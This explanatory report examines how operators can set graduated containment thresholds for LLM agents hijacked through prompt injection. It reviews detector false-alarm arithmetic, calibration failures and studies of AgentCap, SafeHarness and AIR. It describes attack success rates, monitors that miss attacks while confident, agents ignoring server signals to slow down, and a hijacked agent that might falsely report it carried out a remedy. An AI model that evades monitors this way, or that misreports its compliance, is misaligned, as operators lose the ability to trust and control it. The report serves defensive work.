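Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One had an AUROC of 0.879, so it scores a hijacked session higher than a healthy one about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with 2% of sessions attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts were real, a likelihood ratio of about 4. At the retailer's base rate of 1 in 1,000, such an alert would raise the probability of a hijack to only 0.4%, too low even for the rate limit. A stricter threshold would make each alert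 stronger evidence, but the detector would miss more attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a second language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions and looks for a goal the user didn't set. It ranked attacked sessions above normal ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.930. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 9.6% of its alerts would be real when it ran on an open model with its standard decision rule, about five times the attack rate.

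These problems are easy to miss in published evaluations. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. Detectors also generalized poorly across benchmarks. One scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance on that benchmark when trained on a different one.

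*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a finding that formal monitors, which check recorded agent runs against fixed rules, flag 29.3% of benign runs. Even if such a monitor caught every attack, an alert would multiply the odds of an attack by only 3.4.

The detector tested in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) raised a false alarm in every benign session in which an agent recalled something from memory and then sent an email. An agent that looked up a project deadline and emailed it to its team matched the pattern of a data leak because the detector ignored the recipient's address. The false-alarm rate depended on the model, since some models habitually check their memory before they write. An operator who switches models should probably measure the rate again.

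For a similar reason, AWS recommends a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each agent. For a customer-support agent, it suggests tracking the volume of outgoing email and look-ups that cross from one customer to another. The 9:40 email would produce these same signs.

Figures from working deployments are rarer and somewhat better. *ADR* (2026) describes a detection system for a company's agents. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts that reached them to be real and 49% to be false. The other 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly the company's own security tests. The 34% figure would justify revoking a tool if taken at face value, but the most common real finding was an exposed credential, which is a security problem but doesn't necessarily mean an agent was hijacked. Such exposures were fairly frequent at that company.

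### What a low false-alarm rate may hide

A published false-positive rate may be based on very few benign examples. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared scientific computers. It raised no false alarms in 42 benign actions, but Li and colleagues say this doesn't show that false positives are impossible. If the true rate were 7%, that result would still occur about one time in twenty. At that rate, an alert from the retailer's otherwise identical detector would mean a 1.3% probability of compromise instead of 8.3%. A probability of 1.3% justifies a rate limit but not revoking a tool.

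The evaluation of *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 benign queries to set a threshold with at most 1% false alarms, so the threshold depended on the scores of the one or two highest-scoring queries. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) chose its 1% threshold on the same benign data it used for evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors because operators in a real deployment have to choose the threshold beforehand.

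The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. If a detector checks each action separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, an uncompromised session of 200 actions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. An operator has to measure the rate over the same unit that the playbook acts on.

The cost formula also treats each alert in isolation, although the fortieth alert of a morning does more harm than the first if staff have stopped reading carefully. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies agents that fail at their tasks rather than compromised agents, but the same arithmetic applies. Its detector wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, so if 1% of runs fail, only 6% of the flags are correct. The paper recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts that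 the team can handle. That is sensible for alerts that people read, but having a small team isn't a good reason to set a high threshold for automatic blocking.

### A second alert

If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the session, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 90. The probability goes from 8.3% to about 89%, well above the 47% threshold for ending the session.

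Independence here means that a healthy session that sets off the first detector is no more likely than any other healthy session to set off the second. In practice, it is often more likely to do so. Suppose both detectors read the text of incoming email, and a customer writes, "Ignore my last message and refund the order instead." Both may wrongly flag this as an injected instruction. If the second detector flags half of the healthy sessions that the first has flagged, and 90% of the compromised ones, its alert multiplies the odds of compromise by only 1.8. The probability rises to 14%, so the retailer should revoke the refund tool but keep the session running.

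Two detectors that check different things, such as the text of a message and the destination of an outgoing email, are less likely to make the same mistake. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unauthorised agents on company computers, states the general principle: "Detection coverage comes from the union of layers, and confidence from their conjunction." The retailer can send an alert when any detector fires and reserve the strongest responses for cases where different kinds of detector agree.

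The safest way to handle correlation between two detectors is to measure the second on sessions the first has already flagged. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) did this with ordinary security alerts, using a language model as the second detector. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also closed 21 to 31 of 59 alerts about real attacks.

If those rates held for the retailer's agent, an alert that survived the second check would have roughly a 30% to 40% chance of being real. An alert that the model closed would still have about a 3% to 5% chance, which is high enough to keep the rate limit in place. The sample is small and the alerts did not concern agents, so playbooks shouldn't use the exact figures.

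### Why a detector's score is not a probability

Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1. That score can be used as p only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 20% of the sessions with a score of 0.2 are compromised, and likewise for other scores.

One reason scores are wrong is that developers often train detectors on data with a far higher share of attacks than an operator will see. Elkan gives a correction for a change in the base rate. If half of the training examples were attacks and the detector was calibrated on them, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the session is compromised. When only 1 session in 1,000 is compromised, the odds have to be divided by 999, giving a probability of about 0.9%. A retailer whose playbook used the raw score would end the session when it should have applied a rate limit.

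The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and new kinds of attack break that assumption. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of each of three released prompt-injection detectors for 1% false alarms on a clean benchmark, then tested them on other kinds of input. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On the missed attacks, their average confidence that the input was safe stayed between 0.99 and 1.00.

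A standard calibration test can miss this. On one set of data, Biswas found an average calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The overall error was small because harmless inputs, which correctly got low scores, far outnumbered the attacks that also got low scores. A low score is thus poor evidence that an agent hasn't been compromised, and the retailer shouldn't use it to dismiss a suspicious action seen elsewhere.

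Elkan observes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. An operator can use such a detector by grouping labelled sessions by score and counting how many in each group were compromised. Ordinary traffic can supply the healthy sessions, because nearly all of it is healthy. The compromised sessions mostly have to come from staged attacks, so the counts need the base-rate correction.

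### Grades of evidence

Many operators won't have good enough data for any of this. They can use a few grades of evidence instead, defined by what has happened:

- **One anomaly.** A single detector has fired or the agent has done one odd thing, such as opening the account of a customer whom the message doesn't mention.
- **Corroborated signals.** At least two signals from different sources point to the same session.
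- **Confirmed misuse.** Something has happened that has almost no innocent explanation, such as the use of a decoy credential.

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks valid but that no legitimate task needs, planted by the operator where an intruder might find it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of hijacked agents try it but only 1 in 100,000 healthy agents does. The likelihood ratio is 10,000, and one use of the decoy raises the probability of a hijack from 0.1% to 91%. Evidence this strong is valuable because it remains useful when the base rate estimate is badly wrong. If the true base rate is ten times lower, one use still raises the probability to 50%, which is enough to end the session.

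The decoy has to be something the agent would use only if it were misbehaving. A coding agent that searches a whole folder may read the file containing the decoy for innocent reasons, so reading it should count as an anomaly at most. Logging in with the decoy is stronger evidence of misbehavior.

Corroboration also needs a strict definition. An agent that has matched the wrong name may open three wrong accounts, but those look-ups come from one mistake and count as one signal. An attempt to email the account details to an unknown address is a separate signal.

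A person or program also has to check that the evidence exists. In *OpenSec* (2026), language models acted as incident responders in simulated attacks. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of 40 episodes, and it had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. If a model assigns the confidence level, ordinary software should verify that the required records exist before the response begins.

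### Crossing confidence with harm

Most published guidance sorts incidents by severity and leaves out probability. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks whether sensitive data has leaked, whether the assistant has changed records and whether the system is down, and then whether the incident is continuing and the agent has broad permissions. It advises using reversible containment. AWS leaves the severity threshold for automatic containment to each customer. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, recommends reducing an agent's autonomy after an anomaly, for example by pausing its tools or requiring approval, and adjusting thresholds as false alarms come in.

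Li and colleagues set out more definite response levels in AEGIS, which compares an agent's actions with a profile of what its task allows. AEGIS throttles the agent's computing resources for a minor violation, revokes file access for a moderate one, suspends the job for a severe one, and ends the job and revokes the credentials for a critical one. Li and colleagues argue that this avoids the errors of statistical detectors, because an action either fits the profile or doesn't. The check does establish that a violation occurred, but a healthy agent can also violate a badly written profile, so the probability that the agent is compromised still matters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as good as the profile.

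*Agentic SABRE* (2026), which deals with ransomware, allows automatic containment only when the estimated risk is very high and the uncertainty about that estimate is low. It passes other cases above its risk threshold to a person. This seems right when waiting does little harm, but if the agent's next action would send out customer data, uncertainty is a poor reason to let it proceed.

A matrix can combine the grade of evidence with the harm the agent's next action could do. The matrix below applies the cost formula to the retailer, with every harm divided by ten in the first column and multiplied by ten in the last. It uses assumed probabilities of about 0.4%, 14% and 91% for the three grades.

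| Evidence | Small harm, easy to undo (saving a draft reply) | Moderate harm, costly to undo (a $180 refund) | Large harm, impossible to undo (emailing out customer data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anomaly | Alert | Alert | Alert and hold the action for approval |
| Corroborated signals | Rate limit | Revoke the tool | End the session |
| Confirmed misuse | End the session | End the session | End the session |

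One cell departs from the formula. For a single anomaly before an irreversible action, the formula gives a rate limit, but that would let the first email through, so the action is held instead. The hold barely disrupts a healthy agent, as long as someone reviews the action soon.

Under this matrix, the first odd look-up after 9:40 produces only an alert. When the agent tries to email three customers' details to an unknown address, the tool gateway blocks the email and the session ends, because the address adds to the evidence from the look-ups and the harm would be irreversible.

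## What have tests of graduated containment found?

The retailer's matrix uses invented costs and assumed probabilities. A proper test would run the same agent with graduated responses and with only an off switch, then compare the damage and the lost work. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest are tests of three systems from 2026, AgentCap, SafeHarness and AIR. All three tests used benchmarks, which are sets of prepared tasks, rather than field trials.

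### A trust score that falls quickly and recovers slowly

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between an agent and its tools. The gate issues a short-lived permission for each call that passes several checks, one of which involves a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. A normal outcome raises the score to *t* + *r*(1 − *t*), and an anomalous one lowers it to *t*(1 − *d*). By default, the score starts at 0.8, with *r* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.3.

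Each anomaly therefore cuts the score by 30%, and three in a row bring it to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write authority after the second anomaly. After the third, the score is below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes everything and sandboxes the agent, which is close to quarantine.

Recovery takes much longer. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent at 0.392 has a gap of 0.608, which becomes 0.608 × 0.99ⁿ after *n* normal outcomes. The score is back at 0.8 when the gap reaches 0.2, so

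n = ln(0.2 / 0.608) / ln(0.99) ≈ 110.6.

It takes 111 normal outcomes to make up for two anomalies. At two or three actions per customer, the retailer's agent would have to serve roughly 40 to 55 customers to reach that number.

The asymmetry makes sense for a hijacked agent, because the injected text stays in its context and a few harmless actions prove very little. But it also means that a healthy agent recovers slowly from a false alarm. The paper's sample banking policy allows a transfer only if trust is at least 0.8. One anomaly reduces even a perfect score to 0.7, and the agent then needs 41 normal outcomes before it can make a transfer. If 1% of a healthy agent's actions count as anomalies, the policy blocks transfers at least a third of the time.

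A false alarm could have worse effects than that, because the gate counts its own refusals as anomalies, and the paper mentions no exception for refusals caused by low trust. Suppose an uncompromised agent with a trust score of 0.8 sets off one false alarm and then tries twice to make a legitimate payment. The gate refuses both attempts and sandboxes the agent after the second. Anyone who copies this design should probably exempt refusals caused by low trust.

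The score also counts related anomalies separately. If the surrounding software labels every odd look-up anomalous, AgentCap will sandbox an agent after three of them, whether the agent read the 9:40 email or only matched the wrong name.

### How much the settings matter

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied one setting at a time, for 23 configurations in all, and counted the anomalies before sandboxing.

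| Setting | Values tried | Anomalies before sandboxing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per anomaly (*d*) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.7 | 10, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| Recovery rate (*r*) | 0.005 to 0.05 | 3 |
| Threshold for the first restriction | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 |
| Threshold for sandboxing | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting score | 0.6, 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 to 1.0 | 2, 3, 4 |

The range from 1 to 10 follows from the formula. With a 10% loss, for instance, nine anomalies leave a score of 0.8 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.31, and the tenth takes it below 0.3. The sweep confirms that the software applies the formula, but it doesn't measure how much harm a hijacked agent does before the third anomaly, which an operator needs to know to choose a setting. AgentCap also authorised the legitimate request included in each trial, but one request per trial is little evidence of how often false containment would occur over a working day.

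The recovery rate made no difference, presumably because the anomalies came one after another. It would matter a lot in a session where normal actions came between them. With the default settings, an agent that produces one anomaly in every 22 actions, evenly spaced, never has its score fall below 0.3. This is desirable if the anomalies are false alarms, but a problem if they are real.

Other trust scores are calculated quite differently. *DynaTrust* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, gives bad behaviour much more weight than good, so one malicious action can collapse an agent's score if the evidence is strong. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory for agents, an agent starts at 1.0 and can no longer write or delete once its score is below 0.3. Each flagged item lowers the score by at most 0.03, and each further signal counts for slightly less, so by the published formula a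 new agent would need 27 flagged items in a row to fall below the threshold. In AgentCap, an agent's score reaches 0.3 after three anomalies. A threshold copied from one system to another is therefore meaningless without its scoring rule.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gives each tool its own threshold and recalculates permissions at every step. Separate thresholds fit the retailer better than one threshold for all writing, because a draft reply and an email to a stranger carry very different risks.

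### What AgentCap's benchmark results measure

The paper's main results come from a separate experiment, in which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran two OpenAI models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with and without AgentCap. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, with injected instructions in the material that the agent reads. InjecAgent is a similar collection of attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks when nobody attacks |
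|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These large reductions are results for the whole authorization layer, so the zeros in the table are not evidence for graduated containment in particular. The layer also checks, for example, whether a payment's recipient appears in trusted material, such as the user's request. If the recipient's name comes only from an email the agent has read, the gate refuses the payment. Such a refusal can stop an attack even if the trust score never reaches a threshold. Five smaller scenarios in the paper isolate other parts of the layer, such as delegation and forbidden combinations of permissions, but none isolates the trust score.

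Each figure comes from a single run over the task set, so the paper gives no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs. The InjecAgent figures for unattacked tasks are based on only 51 cases built from 17 distinct tasks.

The last column matters more than it seems to, because most real sessions are not attacks. If we apply the AgentDojo figures for GPT-5.4 and assume, as the retailer does, 1 hijack attempt in 1,000 sessions, then AgentCap would prevent an average of about a third of a successful attack per 1,000 sessions and cause about 72 ordinary tasks to fail. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about 200 times as much as a failed task. A leak of customer data may well cost that much, but a $180 refund probably doesn't.

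Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the tool and task descriptions and froze them before the runs. They also tested Progent, in which the model generates policies at runtime. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 78% of unattacked tasks under AgentCap and 68% under Progent. Progent's policies often refused legitimate calls because they didn't cover the arguments used. The systems differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence for writing policies beforehand.

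### SafeHarness withdraws tools in order of risk

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts an agent in steps by withdrawing its tools, which are sorted into five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. Level 0 leaves the agent all of its tools. Level 1 withdraws destructive tools, level 2 also withdraws network tools, level 3 also withdraws tools that execute code, and level 4 leaves only read-only tools.

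A rule engine gives each proposed call a risk score. The system allows calls that score below 0.3 and blocks those that score 0.7 or above. A second language model classifies calls with scores in between as safe, uncertain or unsafe. If a call is unsafe, the system blocks it and moves the agent up one level. If a call is uncertain, the model attributes it to either the user's intentions or an injected instruction. If the model attributes it to an injection, the system blocks the call, restores the environment to its last checkpoint and moves the agent up one level. After five safe actions in a row, the agent moves back down one level.

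The fixed order would work badly for the retailer. Its agent has no tool for deleting things, and email would presumably count as a network tool, so after the first detection the agent could still send out customer data. Withdrawing the tool that could do the suspected harm would make more sense. Recovery after five actions also looks too quick, since the agent could get its email back after serving two or three customers, perhaps with the hidden instruction still in its context.

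Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of hazardous tasks, once without an attack and once under each of five kinds of attack. The agents ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in three different harnesses. The table gives results for the model's non-thinking mode. Unsafe runs are those in which the agent acted unsafely, excluding runs that failed before any safety-critical decision.

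| Harness | Unsafe runs, no protection | Unsafe runs, safety policy in the prompt | Unsafe runs, SafeHarness | Tasks completed, no protection and SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 95.3%, 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 86.5%, 77.9% |
| Agent that learns skills | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 95.3%, 95.1% |

SafeHarness did best in every row, but between a quarter and two fifths of its runs were still unsafe. The paper's text claims reductions of 22.7 to 23.7 points for the model's thinking mode across all three harnesses, but its own table shows a reduction of 14.5 points for the agent with a critic. A written safety policy in the prompt, which adds almost no overhead, achieved between a third and 70% of SafeHarness's gain in the table above.

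The ladder's contribution is unknown because the paper has no ablation (a run with one part switched off) that isolates it. The recovery rule is also essentially untested in that harness, because the single agent could take at most five steps per task and so had practically no chance to earn back a tool it lost.

For the single agent, SafeHarness blocked 174 actions over the 200 unattacked tasks, compared with an average of 196 under each attack. Many of those 174 blocks were probably correct, because the right response to 63% of the tasks in the full benchmark is to refuse. But the experiment can't show how often SafeHarness would restrict a healthy agent doing ordinary work, which a playbook author needs to know.

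The tests used simulated tools. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the evaluator that labelled the finished runs. If the model can't recognise a certain behaviour, it will miss it in both roles. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as judges may introduce bias.

### AIR follows rules written in advance

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system much closer to a playbook. A developer writes the rules before the agent starts. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes an incident in plain language and gives the remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. If a copy of a sensitive file has turned up in an unprotected directory, the agent must delete it and confirm that no other copies remain. The agent then ends its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

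Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5 to run a coding agent, an embodied agent that handles objects in a simulated home, and a computer-use agent that works in a web browser. They judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Average check | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 where possible | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
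| Embodied | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Computer-use | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

The detection rates are high, but Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the same risk categories they tested, which probably made detection easier. Most of the 25 incidents that AIR missed were flaws in code the agent had written, such as a missing default case. Xiao and colleagues attribute these misses to runs in which the agent never reproduced the flaw, but their incident count should already exclude those runs.

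Only 22% of the coding incidents were in categories where a remedy is possible, according to the paper. In the others, the agent had done something like post a sensitive file online or delete one. AIR checks each step after the tool has run, so it can clean up a copied file but can't recall a published one. If AIR were monitoring the retailer's agent, it would detect the email to the outside mailbox some seconds after it was sent.

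AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The household tasks were well chosen because they closely resemble the dangerous ones. In one pair, the agent puts either a fork or a potato in the microwave. Still, zero false alarms in 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The browser result is weaker because 27 of the 35 tasks failed for other reasons, mostly that the agent couldn't handle the web pages. An agent that gets stuck early may never reach an action that could trigger a rule. If only the eight completed tasks count, the true rate could be as high as about 31%. There was no such test for the coding agent.

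The agent waits while AIR checks its last step, so it does no further harm in those 7 to 12 seconds. Uncompromised agents also have to wait, which lengthened safe household tasks from 27 to 40 seconds and safe browser tasks from 65 to 91. AgentCap's checks don't need a language model, and each takes a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds. A retailer could run that kind of check on every call and keep the slower one, which makes finer distinctions, for a few tools.

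### Written steps and improvised ones

In one ablation of AIR, Xiao and colleagues removed the remedy from each rule but kept the detection, so the agent was alerted to the problem but had to work out its own response instead of following a preset one.

| Agent | Success with written remedy | Success with its own | Time with written remedy | Time with its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied | 92.3% | 81.0% | 22.2 s | 28.7 s |
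| Computer-use | 97.7% | 76.6% | 25.9 s | 34.6 s |

Agents with a written remedy succeeded more often and finished sooner. They failed in about 2% of the computer-use incidents, compared with 23% when they had to improvise. This is the best experimental evidence so far that containment steps written in advance help an agent, although it comes from one model and a modest number of incidents. Every incident also matched a rule written for it, so the experiment can't show what happens when a rule fires on an incident its author didn't foresee. In that case, a written remedy might be worse than improvisation.

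When GPT-5 wrote the rules from three examples and a sample of the risky tasks, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, but some of the remedies were impossible to carry out, such as restoring a file that no longer existed. A person should test each remedy before relying on it.

A second ablation looked at the blocking rules that AIR writes after an incident. Over three rounds of the same tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the embodied agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the computer-use agent. The new rules prevented most repeats, but the experiment didn't measure whether they also blocked safe tasks.

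### Should the affected agent contain itself?

AIR depends on the agent that caused the incident to recognise it and carry out the remedy. This worked in the experiments, where the agent had usually just followed a risky request and had no reason to resist cleaning up. But an agent following an outsider's instructions may ignore the remedy, or report that it has complied when it hasn't.

Even uncompromised agents don't reliably follow such signals. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured whether agents obey messages from a server telling them to keep out, slow down or warn their operator. Among agents that received the message to keep out, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always complied, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o complied only 55% to 75% of the time. The message to slow down had no measurable effect, and none of the 100 warnings reached the operator. The gateway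 therefore has to enforce any rate limit, since a message in the agent's context evidently won't slow it down.

Xiao and colleagues recognise that AIR's reliability depends on how well the agent reasons. They suggest that the agent could report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a person, but AIR as tested has no confidence levels. A rule either detects an incident or doesn't, and every detection ends the task, so AIR tests prepared responses more than graduated ones.

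A separate model could choose the response instead. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested this for ordinary security incidents. The model picks an action from a short closed list, which includes blocking a network address, killing a process and quarantining a file. Conventional software then checks the details and builds the command. In a live exercise, the model sometimes named an imprecise target or drifted from the intended action, and the checks caught both kinds of error before any command ran.

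The same design has a guard layer that checks alerts for injected instructions. It caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25% for the unprotected model, and wrongly blocked 1 of 1,000 harmless ones. The median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for checking every action. For a hijacked agent, it might be sensible for the gateway to hold the agent's calls immediately while a slower model chooses the next step.

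### Graduated responses against simpler rules

Two other studies compare a graduated rule with an alternative, though neither did so on a running agent.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a policy that gives an agent one of six levels of authority, based on a readiness score that combines trust, stability and risk. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the policy immediately cuts the agent's authority to the level that the new score supports. Authority rises only one level at a time, after three good readings in a row. They compared this policy with a symmetric one, which needs three readings to move in either direction.

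On 100 simulated records with a sudden decline, the first policy cut authority immediately and the symmetric policy took two intervals longer. When the same decline took 5 to 20 intervals, the first policy restricted authority in only 4 of the 100 records. It left the agent with more authority than its score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 for the symmetric policy. The first policy responds only to sudden drops, so a gradual decline doesn't trigger it, however far the score falls.

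The test used no language model, and its thresholds are uncalibrated design choices. But the weakness follows from the rule itself, so it would also appear in a real deployment. A series of small oddities revealed that the retailer's agent had been hijacked. A playbook needs a trigger for accumulated suspicion as well as one for sudden jumps. AgentCap's score, which adds up anomalies, provides the first kind.

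In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model at Amazon that assigns each proposed tool call one of five responses: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block. In their main test, only a block stops the call. The untrained model, given the same prompt, flagged 96.7% of policy-breaking calls with one of the three strongest responses, yet 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. After ten rounds of training, it flagged 96.8% of these calls, and 8.2% of the attacks succeeded.

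Detection had hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from choosing "block" where the untrained model had chosen something milder. But the share of harmless episodes with at least one blocked call also rose, from 3.6% to 7.5%. An intermediate response such as "verify" offers protection only if selecting it triggers some action. In a deployment, a person would verify the call or software would modify it, and the results might be quite different.

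Blocking every flagged call would stop more attacks but also interrupt more harmless work. Shang and colleagues can calculate that trade-off from stored decisions, because every external guard in their test judged the same recorded calls. But when a gateway refuses a live agent's call, the agent may give up, ask the user or try another tool, and the recording contains none of those actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, scores from recorded runs may not reveal the true balance between missed attacks and false blocks. An operator can use old logs to choose a first set of thresholds, but has to run the agent with the responses switched on to find out what those thresholds do.

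## Why set thresholds before an incident or exercise?

The retailer can choose its thresholds months ahead or leave the choice to whoever is on duty when the alert arrives at 9:41. Several arguments favour choosing ahead, but some of them justify only a fast first step, or a named person with the power to act.

### Speed

In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a test of software that helps people judge intrusion alerts, participants working without its help took about three minutes per alert, even though they didn't have to confer with anyone. An agent can do a lot of harm in that time, so the first containment step has to be automatic, which requires a threshold. If the retailer doesn't choose one, the vendor's default applies.

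Speed matters less than people sometimes suggest. SANS, a security-training institute, estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people do. But in the July 2026 incident that SANS uses as its example, the attacking agent spent three days on quiet reconnaissance before the full attack on the fourth, so staff had time to confer. The monitoring software raised alerts, but they came over a weekend and a rule set in advance gave them the wrong severity, so nobody on call got a page.

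The argument for setting thresholds in advance also doesn't apply to slower decisions, such as when to restart an agent. And if the gateway can hold a risky action, people have time to discuss it.

### Pressure to keep the service running

Stopping an agent has immediate, obvious drawbacks, while the harm it prevents is only probable. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) notes that shutting down a customer-facing assistant may be the safest choice but expensive. A manager watching the queue grow may give that expense too much weight.

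A modest bias can change the decision. After one alert, the probability that the retailer's agent has been hijacked is 8.3%, above the 4.8% threshold for revoking its refund tool. If the manager counts the extra disruption at twice its real cost, the threshold rises to 30 / (30 + 300), or 9.1%, and the agent keeps the tool.

This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much such pressure affects decisions about agents. Pressure can also have the opposite effect, since a manager who has just read about a breach elsewhere may shut everything down at the first anomaly. The sales department can still argue for high thresholds at a planning meeting, but the security staff have time to object there, and the agreed figures stay on record.

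### Authority

Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. They warn that no one responds unless these groups have agreed who does what. Suppliers complicate this further, and MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors.

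Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, saw this problem on a small scale when they staged unannounced exercises at a network defence centre. A junior technician who had finally noticed an attack had three reports rejected for lack of detail, and later said they had lost time working out whom to inform and when. OpenAI's staff were similarly unsure in September whether the run should already have stopped.

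The argument about authority is probably the best supported of these, but it doesn't require thresholds. The retailer could establish who decides by letting the duty manager end any session at any time, without specifying when a session should be ended.

### Consistency, testing and audit

Trade guides such as TechTarget's *How to create an incident response playbook* usually claim that playbooks make responses more consistent. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for a related claim. In the study, ten junior security analysts decided which real and simulated network alerts were worth passing to a senior colleague. Five followed a written process that listed the evidence to collect, and five worked in their own way.

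On the alerts that a senior analyst had also labelled, the analysts using the process were right 92% of the time and the others 82%. All of the difference came from the alerts that deserved attention, which the two groups got right 88.6% and 65.9% of the time. Scores also varied less among the analysts using the process, who each got 18 or 19 out of 20 right, while the others got between 14 and 18.

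An analyst in the unstructured group dismissed a real alert because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets. The centre had no such limit for that type of alert. Kersten and colleagues later learned that 50 was a cut-off for a different attack, password guessing. So analysts who have no written threshold may still use one, and it may be wrong for the alert they are handling.

The study can't show that thresholds help, because the process deliberately contained none. The analysts who used it also had extra training and were the first five recruits rather than a randomly chosen half. The senior analyst who supplied the correct answers appears to have helped write the process, which may have favoured its users.

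People can also find mistakes in a written rule before an incident exposes them. Stevens and colleagues asked twelve professionals to write two playbooks each, and outside experts, working only from the text, judged 11 of the 24 too thin for real use. After an incident, an auditor can compare the time of the second alert with the time the tool was revoked. If the playbook says only "use judgement", the auditor has to decide whether the response was reasonable while already knowing the outcome.

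### Do rules beat judgement?

The best-known evidence comes from psychology and medicine. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions from a formula or other fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rules kept their advantage over more experienced experts.

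*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) was less favourable. It covered only rules for diagnosing disease and found them rarely better than doctors' judgement. Generally, whichever method missed fewer diagnoses also cleared fewer patients. Some of the apparent differences in skill may therefore come from the rule and the doctor using different thresholds, and an organisation can choose its threshold openly.

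These results apply only partly to agents. A good prediction rule usually comes from many past cases with known outcomes, and few operators have more than a handful of confirmed hijacks. A retailer that sets a threshold by guessing its costs and base rate has a fixed rule, but not the kind that did well in these studies. Attackers can also change their behavior to stay below a cut-off, whereas patients don't adjust their symptoms to do so.

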